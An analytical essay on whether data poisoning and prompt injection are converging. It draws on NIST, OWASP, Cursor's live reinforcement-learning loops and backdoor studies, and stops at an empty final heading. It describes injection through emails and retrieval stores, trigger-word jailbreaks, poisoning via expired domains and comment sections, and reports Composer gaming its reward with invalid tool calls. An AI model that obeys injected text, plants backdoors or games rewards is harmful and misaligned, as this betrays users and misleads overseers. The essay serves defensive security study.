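# Data Poisoning and Prompt Injection: Is the Boundary Between Training-Time and Inference-Time Attacks Disappearing?

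## The two attacks and the claim that they are merging

Data poisoning and prompt injection are two ways of attacking a large language model with text. In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in the text that a trained model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its developer or user.

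Security researchers have usually treated data poisoning and prompt injection as separate threats because developers trained models rarely, privately and at great expense, whereas anyone could enter text into a finished model. This practical distinction weakens if fine-tuning becomes cheap and developers release new versions often, because they may train a model on text it received in use only days earlier.

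### Weights, context and training

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. To answer a question, the software splits all the text it has been given into short pieces called tokens and uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

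The context is all the text the model processes when it answers. It includes the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, the conversation so far, and any documents, web pages or tool results that the application has fetched. Answering does not normally change the weights. Two people who start new conversations get the same weights, and what the first person typed does not affect the second conversation unless the application saved it.

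A model assigns probability p(y | c, w) to an answer y, given a context c and weights w. Poisoning changes w, and injection changes c.

Training sets w in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates them with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of raw internet text, which is plentiful but low in quality. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it the same way on a small, carefully made set of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Customers can fine-tune the result again, through an online service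 or on weights that the developer has released.

Every stage takes in text, so an attacker can target any of them. Pretraining is the most exposed because developers scrape its data from many public sources, but preference learning may also draw on a large number of human participants.

### One example of each attack

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, gives a simple example of poisoning in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. A competitor writes falsified documents and gets them into a model's training set, and the model's answers then reflect the falsehoods.

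Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a certain signal, the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trigger word that works as a universal jailbreak, meaning that including it in a prompt gets the model past its restrictions on any topic. Without the trigger the model may behave normally, which makes a backdoor hard to find by testing. The attack requires both poison during training and the trigger during use, so a standard form of poisoning has always been partly an inference-time attack. Vassilev and colleagues remark that, among attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers, backdoors are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

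In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. For example, a customer gets a shop's chatbot to approve a refund by telling it to ignore the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the model reads while working. For example, an attacker sends an email containing instructions, and the victim's email assistant reads it and forwards other messages to the attacker. The user has typed nothing wrong and is usually the one harmed. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

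### Causative and exploratory attacks

The distinction is older than language models. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) considered attacks on systems such as spam filters and network intrusion detectors. They used "causative" for attacks that alter the training process by influencing the training data. "Exploratory" attacks leave training alone and try to discover something about the learner, for instance by probing it with inputs.

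Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) widened the exploratory class to include any exploitation of a trained classifier's mistakes, and modeled both classes as games. The defender moves first and chooses a learning procedure H, which turns a training set X into a classifier f = H(X). In the exploratory game, the attacker chooses only a procedure for producing the inputs on which f will run, and may use whatever is known about X and f to do so. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure that shapes X. The defender's loss in both games is the total cost of f's errors on those inputs. The attacker's additional choice is the only formal difference between the games, so a causative attacker has every option that an exploratory attacker has.

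Their spam example shows how small the difference can be in practice. A spammer plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail with the same words in another order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words occur cannot tell the two apart. If it trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it will let the sales pitch through. Barreno and colleagues see timing as the main limitation, because the filter has to retrain on the decoys before the campaign starts. The decoy and the spam arrive by the same route, and the decoy is a causative attack only because the defender later trains on it.

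Barreno and colleagues cite a theoretical result, proved by Kearns and Li in 1993, on how much of the training data an attacker must control. In general, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can prevent a learner from achieving an error rate of at most ε if β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 1 per cent, the threshold is just under 1 per cent of the data. The result applies to one formal model of learning and does not carry over directly to language models, but it explains why later work pays so much attention to the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker controls.

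The 2006 paper also briefly discusses online learning, in which a system trains continuously on the data it receives. Barreno and colleagues warned that this "potentially simplifies causative attacks", since an adversary has the opportunity to shape each change, and that such gradual attacks may be hard to detect. Today's worry about short update cycles is based on the same mechanism.

Researchers studying poisoning adopted their vocabulary; *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, uses it to classify attacks on learning algorithms. Prompt injection fits the exploratory class only loosely. It doesn't alter training, but a spam filter can only give a wrong verdict, whereas a language model can follow the attacker's instructions and, if it has tools, carry them out.

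### Where NIST and OWASP draw the line

Vassilev and colleagues keep the traditional split between attacks on the training stage and attacks on a deployed model almost unchanged, calling it "one major division". They sort attackers by what they control. Control of training data allows data poisoning, and query access (the ability to send the model prompts) allows direct injection. Control of resources, meaning the documents or pages the model takes in at run time, allows indirect injection. They add control of the model itself, which covers both a supplier who offers a maliciously built model for download and a customer who uses a fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals.

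Retrieval fits this scheme less neatly. Many applications keep a store of documents, search it for each question and paste the best matches into the context. If somebody plants a false document in the store, the model's weights don't change, but the document stays there and takes effect whenever a user's question retrieves it. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" and classify it as indirect prompt injection. They mention Phantom, a research framework in which one poisoned document can serve several of an attacker's aims.

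OWASP's 2025 list draws the boundary elsewhere. Its definition of data poisoning covers pretraining data, fine-tuning data and "embedding data", which is text converted into the numerical vectors commonly used to search such stores. Two of its poisoning scenarios name prompt injection as a means. In one, weak filtering lets an attacker insert misleading data by injection. The entry does not specify whether that data ends up in a training set or only in a store, which matters because only data in a training set would change the model's weights.

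The current OWASP list dates from August 2026 and, according to OWASP (2026), draws on thousands of real-world incidents as well as expert judgement. Prompt injection ranks first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported relatively few recorded incidents of it. Data and model poisoning is a separate entry, which SC Media also lists among the ten. The security vendor Invicti reports that poisoning has dropped from fourth to fifth, but the changes in scope matter more than the ranks. By its account, the injection entry now extends to "memory persistence", while the poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". If so, OWASP still separates the two attacks, but its injection entry now includes persistent effects, which used to distinguish poisoning.

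OWASP also keeps a list for agents, systems in which a model works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* records entry ASI06 as "Memory & Context Poisoning". In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the entry explains that an agent may process untrusted input and also carry it forward. The vendor Vectorize, in *OWASP ASI06*, says that attackers can plant content in places such as retrieval stores, vector databases and conversation history, and that it can take effect days or weeks later. Vectorize contrasts this with ordinary prompt injection, which it says ends with the session. That contrast is hard to reconcile with Invicti's account of the 2026 injection entry. One false document in a retrieval store can therefore count as injection for NIST, as poisoning in OWASP's 2025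 list, and as memory poisoning in OWASP's list for agents.

Another OWASP guide, the AI Exchange, divides the threats between two chapters. *2. Input threats* covers attacks on a deployed system, including prompt injection, and *3. Development-time threats* covers threats while a system is being built. The division is slightly blurred, because the development chapter also advises on protecting the stored plans that an agent works from. It adds that plan stores in live use also fall under another control, which covers the integrity of data that supplements a model's input.

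### Five contrasts

In their textbook forms, the two attacks differ in what access they need, how soon they take effect, how long they last, how many users they reach, and how a defender removes them.

The two attacks can use the same access, although access looks like the firmest of the five differences between them. The poisoner needs a way into the training data, while the injector needs only a prompt box, or a page or email that the model will read. NIST defines one capability as inserting or modifying training samples, and the other as modifying documents or web pages that a model takes in at run time. A single edit to a page that developers scrape for training data and assistants also visit uses both capabilities.

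An injection takes effect as soon as the model reads it. Poisoned data has no effect until a model is trained on it and the new weights are released, and a poisoner outside the company cannot hurry either step. This delay also gives the defender time to test the model before release. Barreno and colleagues proposed testing a newly trained system on a set of known intrusions and their variants, where an unusual number of misses could point to a compromise.

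Data poisoning affects a model for as long as its weights are in use, and can survive further training. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived both fine-tuning by users and additional safety training. Injected text stops affecting the model once it leaves the context, unless it has been saved to memory.

One set of model weights may serve many applications and all their users, so a single act of poisoning can affect people who never encountered the planted text. An injection, by contrast, affects only the sessions in which a model reads it. This difference in reach is a matter of degree, though. A popular web page can enter a great many sessions, and Vassilev and colleagues describe injected emails that spread like worms by getting each victim's assistant to send similar messages to the victim's contacts. Conversely, if a firm fine-tunes a model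 on poisoned data for its own staff's use, the poisoning affects only that staff.

The difference between the two attacks perhaps matters most when a defender tries to undo them. A defender can undo an injection by deleting the page or closing the session, but nobody can delete a sentence from a model's weights that way. Vassilev and colleagues discuss two options for privacy cases, where a person asks a developer to remove their data from a trained model. Exact unlearning means retraining from scratch or from an earlier saved version. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights to cancel the influence of certain records, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Both require a list of the records to forget, which the victim of a poisoning attack may not have. OWASP recommends putting user-supplied information in a vector database so that developers can change it without retraining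 the whole model. This is sound advice about removal because it moves the danger from the weights to the retrieval store.

### The claim in four parts

Several security writers draw the boundary less strictly but still keep it. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* comes close to claiming that the attacks are merging. It says data poisoning is "no longer strictly a risk during the training" of models and now extends to retrieval from external sources. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is a Data Poisoning Attack?* quotes a definition of "knowledge poisoning" that also covers both training data and the external sources an application uses. Mukherjee (2025), in *Understanding LLM Poisoning*, distinguishes injection, which happens at inference time (while the model is answering), from poisoning, which corrupts "the model itself". Yet she also counts retrieval sources among the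 targets of poisoning, even though a document in a retrieval store does not change the model.

These are changes in what the word "poisoning" covers. They do not establish that text met in use now reaches the weights, or that it does the same thing once there. Saying that the two attacks are merging could mean any of four things:

1. Entry: the same planted text can serve both attacks.
2. Delay: the time before that text reaches the weights is shrinking.
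3. Effect: the resulting behaviour is the same whichever way the text got in.
4. Defence: the same defences cover both.

Some can hold while others fail. Entry is the easiest to satisfy, since it requires only a source that models read during use and that developers also collect training data from. It would fail if developers kept such material out of training, or filtered it well enough that planted text rarely survived.

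The delay claim concerns the update interval, the time between one deployed version of a model's weights and the next. Barreno and colleagues' spammer depended entirely on this interval. It is shortest in test-time learning, where a system updates its weights during use on the inputs it has just received, so reading and training are nearly one event. With any longer interval, the defender has some time to inspect the data, and how much depends on the system.

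The claim that the two attacks have the same effect is the hardest to settle by reasoning alone. If d is the planted text and w′ the weights after training on data that include it, the claim is that p(y | c, w′) resembles p(y | c + d, w). That is, a model that has trained on the text but no longer has it in context answers much like a model that is reading it. There is good reason to doubt this for pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the pages it trains on. If a page contains an order to reveal a password, training on it makes the model more likely to write such orders but doesn't reward it for obeying them. The claim is more plausible when the training example shows a model obeying, as can happen if a developer trains on the recorded work of an agent that encountered an injected instruction.

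Vassilev and colleagues list mostly different defences for the two attacks. Against poisoning, dataset publishers can issue cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader check whether a web page's content has changed since it was collected, and developers can filter their training data. Against indirect injection, developers can train models to rank instructions by how far they trust the source, mark off untrusted text in the prompt, or run detectors over it. One recommendation applies to both attacks, which is to assume that the model may produce malicious output and to limit what that output can do. Barreno and colleagues found a similarly small overlap in 2006. They suggested regularisation (a penalty on overly complex classifiers) against causative attacks, keeping information secret against exploratory ones, and randomising the classifier's decision boundary against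 some targeted attacks of either type. Limiting what a model's output can do would help just as much if the model were merely unreliable, so its use against both attacks is weak evidence that they have become one.

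## How often models are updated, and what an update costs

The delay claim assumes that retraining a model has become cheap and that developers now do it often. Each assumption holds for some models, but not always for the same ones.

### Why fine-tuning became cheap

In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. For each weight, the training software commonly stores a gradient (the direction to move it), two running averages that steady the movement, and a more precise copy of the weight. Together with the weight itself, these take up about 16 bytes. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs about 128 gigabytes of memory for training, compared with 16 gigabytes for running it.

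Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. Take one layer of a model, a table of weights W with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns:

W′ = W + BA

The developer chooses a small rank, r. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r(d + k) numbers, whereas W holds dk. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W has 16,777,216 weights, while A and B together have 65,536, or about 0.4 per cent of that number. At rank 64, the share is about 3 per cent. BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 table, so every weight in the layer can change, but only in patterns that multiplying two thin tables can produce.

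LoRA saves far more memory than computation. Federico Cassano led research on Composer 2, a programming model from the AI code editor company Cursor. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he counts training as roughly three passes through the model: one to produce the output, one to carry the error back through the layers, and one to work out the change to each weight. LoRA shrinks only the last pass, so it can save at most about a third of the computation.

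*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits LoRA and similar methods with making fine-tuning accessible to individual developers. Hosted services usually charge by the training token, so the cost is easy to estimate. Suppose a shop trains a model on 10,000 customer conversations of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 15 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the run would cost $15. Collecting and checking the conversations would probably cost much more.

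Testing the updated model also costs money, and LoRA does not make testing cheaper. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken the safety training of a model that already followed instructions, so developers have reason to test each new version even if they aren't worried about an attacker. LoRA does make an update easier to undo, because a developer who has kept A and B in a separate adapter file can restore the original model by deleting that file. But people also share adapter files online, and Li and colleagues list publishing a backdoored adapter among the ways to attack a model.

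### Cursor's two training loops

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject.

In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. A model that maximises its reward will therefore make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. The training method, called a policy gradient, moves the weights in the direction of

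R × ∇ log p(y | c, w)

averaged over many suggestions. Here R is the reward and y is the suggestion the model made in context c. A positive reward makes the same suggestion more likely in similar contexts, and a negative reward makes it less likely. The model does not learn to reproduce the text in c. That text affects the weights only through what the model did after reading it and how the user responded.

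This calculation works only for suggestions that came from the current weights. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to its users and collect fresh data before it can take another training step. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues wrote about Tab. They noted that most other providers released a new model every few months. The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted those suggestions at a 28 per cent higher rate.

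In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a much larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give these steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
2. Software in the editor and on Cursor's servers converts the users' responses into rewards.
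3. Cursor calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the checkpoint, and the next round of collection can begin.

A full cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could ship several versions in a day. Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are modest for a loop that uses so much data, though Cursor could repeat it often.

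The Composer loop adjusts all the model's weights rather than relying on cheaper fine-tuning, and Cassano put Cursor's hardware at tens of thousands of graphics processors. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model went into that base and the rest into Cursor's own training. A small firm can afford to train an adapter, but it could not copy this loop without far more money and a large number of active users.

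Copying new weights to the servers takes up little of the five hours. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the cloud company that supplied much of the infrastructure, told Sequoia Capital that the transfer usually took under a minute during Composer's simulated training, and that a server then paused for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights. Cassano said the live loop used the same technology. Most of the time must therefore go into gathering data, training and testing.

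He also said that Cursor was trying to shorten the interval but would eventually have to lengthen it, because agents were taking on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues explain in the Composer article that most users responded within an hour of a suggested edit, but someone who leaves an agent working in the background may check the result only every few hours. So the update interval may stop shrinking well before it approaches zero.

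### Whether the loops still run

Cassano spoke of the Composer loop as current a couple of weeks after Composer 2 launched. Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026) dated the launch to 19 March. There is little later evidence of whether the loop continued. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says Composer 2.5 was trained with reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of Cursor's software, and does not mention live training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* announced a larger model, which Cursor trained with Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, and does not mention live training either.

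SpaceX then bought Cursor, completing the purchase in August (Cursor, 2026). In a help page from that month, *Grok 4.6*, Cursor assured customers that Composer would remain available. By 4 November, the menu on the company's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok but no longer Composer, and on 30 November the editor became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). These changes don't show that Cursor stopped the loop, since a company can train on live use without advertising it. But it is safest to read the five-hour figure as a description of Cursor in the spring of 2026, and the undated account of Tab needs the same caution.

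Other companies could rent much of what such a loop requires. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a statement from Moonshot's Kimi team that Cursor used the team's model through Fireworks' hosted reinforcement learning platform. Dzhulgakov said that Fireworks helped many customers with this kind of fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning can run entirely on simulated tasks, so his remark is not evidence that those customers update their models from live use, let alone every few hours.

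### New models and new data

Developers of large general models now release new versions every few weeks. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs*, a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded pages for seven new models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI between 12 August and 22 September 2026. The pages for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash appeared 20 days apart. Old versions can disappear quickly too. On 3 September GitHub (2026) gave users of its Copilot coding assistant 29 days' notice that it would withdraw four models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

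A poisoner needs to know when a model was last trained on outside text, and its release date alone doesn't show this. Cursor's own models are an example.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Days since previous row | Pretrained base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 19 March | – | Kimi K2.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | 18 May | 60 | Kimi K2.5 again |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 51 | New, trained from scratch |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 35 | Same as Grok 4.5 |
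| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 40 | New and larger |

The date for Grok 4.5 comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) confirms the change of base in September. Two of the four later releases reused an existing base. A web page planted in April 2026 could not have reached Composer 2.5 through its base, Kimi K2.5, because Moonshot had finished training that model before then. The page could still have entered through Cursor's extra pretraining on code, but Cursor has not disclosed what that data contained. Much of the difference between Composer 2.5 and its predecessor lay in synthetic tasks, of which Cursor used 25 times as many.

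Some developers publish a training-data cutoff, the date of the newest material in a model's pretraining data. This is more useful than a release date for estimating the delay, but later training stages may use newer data, and the cutoff does not show when the developer copied any particular page. A page published well before the cutoff may have changed since the developer copied it.

Outside data clearly did reach the weights of Grok 4.5, whose training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how users and agents worked with code and software tools. Cursor does not say what period the data covered, so the delay between recording and training could have been weeks or years. It does say that an earlier snapshot of its own codebase got into the training data by accident and gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the snapshot from the data for future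 models, but that does not change Grok 4.5. A company that accidentally trains on its own code could also miss a file planted by an attacker among trillions of tokens.

### How long a poisoner waits

The time between planting a text and seeing its effect is the sum of four waits:

delay = collection + training + deployment + trigger

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for the developer to close the batch that includes the text, train the model, and test and deploy it, and then for somebody to use the trigger. An attacker who uses prompt injection skips the first three waits but still has to wait for a victim's model to read the page.

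The table compares three cycles. Every number in it is an assumption except the five-hour length of Cursor's cycle. Each case assumes that the text arrives halfway through the collection period, which lasts a year, a week, or, for Cursor, two of the five hours. Each also assumes that a day passes before anyone uses the trigger or, for the injection, before a model reads the page.

| Attack | Collection | Training | Testing and deployment | Trigger or reading | Total |
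|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, yearly cycle | 183 days | 90 days | 60 days | 1 day | 334 days |
| Poisoning, weekly cycle | 3.5 days | 0.5 days | 1 day | 1 day | 6 days |
| Poisoning, five-hour cycle | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 28 hours |
| Injection | none | none | none | 24 hours | 24 hours |

On these numbers, poisoning takes 333 days longer than injection in the yearly cycle, 5 days longer in the weekly cycle and 4 hours longer in the five-hour cycle. The extra delay falls by a factor of about 2,000 from the slowest cycle to the fastest. In the five-hour cycle, the wait for a trigger makes up most of the total time, so an even faster cycle would hardly help the attacker. An attacker who can supply the trigger, or who plants behaviour that needs no trigger, would see results within about 4 hours.

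The defender has only the same 4 hours to find the planted text before it takes effect. People could review a sample of the data if the model were updated yearly, or perhaps weekly, but a five-hour cycle that runs through the night needs mostly automatic checks. Even this short cycle leaves a delay that prompt injection does not, during which a developer can refuse to deploy a bad checkpoint. A system that updated its weights within a single session would remove most of that delay.

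The table also favours the poisoner by assuming that the poison works the first time. While an injection only has to influence one answer, a poisoned interaction has to change weights that thousands of other interactions are changing at the same time.

### Noise, testing and overwriting

Large batches make that harder. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's reward signal as noisy and say training needs large batches to make progress. Part of the reason, according to Dzhulgakov, is that Cursor can have the model attempt the same task many times in simulation and compare the results, whereas a real user's request produces only one attempt. Assuming a batch of 2 billion tokens and 100,000 tokens per attacker session, an attacker controls 0.005 per cent of the batch with one session and needs 200 to control 1 per cent. However, the attacker's share may not be the right measure if success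 depends on the number of poisoned examples.

Dilution also depends on whether the attacker can add sessions as the batch grows. Quadrupling the batch cuts the influence of one fixed session to a quarter and halves the random noise in the average update. An attacker who opens accounts in proportion to the traffic therefore keeps the same influence, with less noise to hide it. The fast update loop also allows nearly five attempts a day, which is the gradual manipulation that Barreno and colleagues warned of in 2006. Batches may also shrink, since Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, where a single user would contribute far more of the data.

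Cursor's tests before each release check for regressions, so they should catch a checkpoint that has become worse at programming, but they can miss a backdoor, which need not affect performance on any test that lacks its trigger. Jackson and colleagues also report two faults that Composer learned without any attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward. A gradual drift like this can presumably pass a test that compares each checkpoint with the one before.

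They argue that live training makes such faults easier to catch than simulation does, because users who want to get work done will object. The argument is persuasive for behaviour that users can see, but not for a backdoor that no ordinary user triggers, since nobody will complain about it.

Frequent updates might remove poison sooner as well as let it in sooner. As an illustration, if each update on honest data removed a tenth of a planted behaviour, half of it would be gone after about 6.6 updates, or 33 hours in a five-hour cycle and more than six weeks in a weekly one. This is plausible for a bad habit that appears in everyday use, because users keep penalising it. A backdoor would probably fade more slowly, because honest data rarely contains the trigger and so does little to change the response. The research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, in which backdoors survived further training,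 is consistent with this, though it does not test a loop like Cursor's.

Poison disappears more reliably when a developer returns to an older base model and leaves out the contaminated data. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, so any poison that live users had planted only in Composer 2's weights would not have carried over directly. It could have returned if Cursor had reused the recorded interactions. Poison could also return if a developer used the earlier model's output to train the next one. Groups of AI agents built many of the training tasks for Grok 4.5, which Cursor describes as one way it used the previous model to speed up work on the next.

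## Web pages that serve as both training data and live reading

An attacker who adds a paragraph to a public web page has two chances to attack AI systems with it. An AI agent might open the page that afternoon while answering its user's question. A crawler, which is software that copies web pages in bulk, might also collect the page the next week, and a developer might use the copy to pretrain a model released the next year.

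For the live attack to work, a search result or a link has to lead the agent to the page. The software that prepares the page for the model has to keep the paragraph, and the model has to follow the paragraph's instructions. If the attacker wants more than a distorted summary, the agent must also have a tool that can do harm, such as a terminal or a payment account.

The training attack has more steps, and the attacker can observe hardly any of them. The paragraph has to be on the page when the crawler visits, and it has to pass the developer's filters. The model has to learn something from it among a huge number of other documents, and later training must not erase what it learned. Someone then has to enter a prompt that triggers the learned behavior.

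### From a comment box to a training set

Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could carry out the early steps of poisoning a dataset. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than files, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and choose what people who later download the dataset receive from it. The buyer also controls what a live agent sees when it follows an old link to that domain.

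Carlini and colleagues also considered edits to Wikipedia, and estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of its tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) converts that to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). That paper instead examines comment sections, which let strangers add text to pages across the web.

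Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in a training set as a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the one before:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many open datasets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced comments in the saved copies with short planted questions and answers, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the copies through software like that used to prepare Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates suggests that planted text would survive on about 0.13 per cent of all the pages.

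At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts fail because the page has no comment section. On pages that have one, about 4 per cent of comments survive, so roughly 6,300 posted comments would be enough.

The simulation leaves out moderators and spam filters, which could raise the number a great deal. In a separate count, only 23 per cent of pages with comment sections had forms that accepted posts without an account. Only 7.2 per cent of pages passed the training-data filters even with their original comments, so the filters were mostly rejecting poor pages and did little to stop planted text.

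Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in better prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this step with GPT-4o-mini and found that it usually removed the crudest backdoors but left most plain falsehoods in place. Claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3 per cent of documents, compared with 6.7 per cent for a nonsense trigger string and 1.2 per cent for passages of random characters.

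### How many documents a backdoor needs

The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch to measure how much poison a backdoor requires. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as many tokens and on twice as many. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They ran every combination three times.

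The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 unfamiliar passages with and without the trigger. They compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

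The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was no harder to poison than the smallest one, although it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

Earlier studies had usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. In the largest training set here, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. For the smallest model at the standard amount of data, it is about 7,000 documents. Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant, a developer can't make poisoning harder by training on more text, as they could if success depended on the percentage. A larger dataset also gives the attacker more places to plant documents. Filtering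 still helps, because if a filter removes nine poisoned documents in ten, the attacker has to plant 2,500 to get 250 through.

The theoretical threshold that Kearns and Li proved in 1993 does not rule this out, because it concerns an attacker who wants to raise a learner's overall error rate, and a backdoor does not change ordinary performance.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a halfway checkpoint, and varied the poison rate between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success much better than the rate did. Putting many of them in a single batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model has to learn the behaviour over several training steps. If so, an attacker targeting a live training loop such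 as Cursor's would do better to spread the poison over several updates than to concentrate it in one.

They also kept training these models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about why. This is modest evidence that frequent updates on clean data weaken a backdoor, and the result may not apply to other behaviours.

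The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an ordinary company does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success for a given number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A firm that fine-tunes on its customers' messages therefore can't count on a large number of clean messages to cancel the effect of a few poisoned ones. The Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so it would probably have passed an ordinary safety test.

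These backdoors made models produce gibberish, German or harmful text, but none made a model take an action. Planting a more complicated behaviour may take more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they considered earlier evidence on this inconclusive.

### From planted documents to commands on a computer

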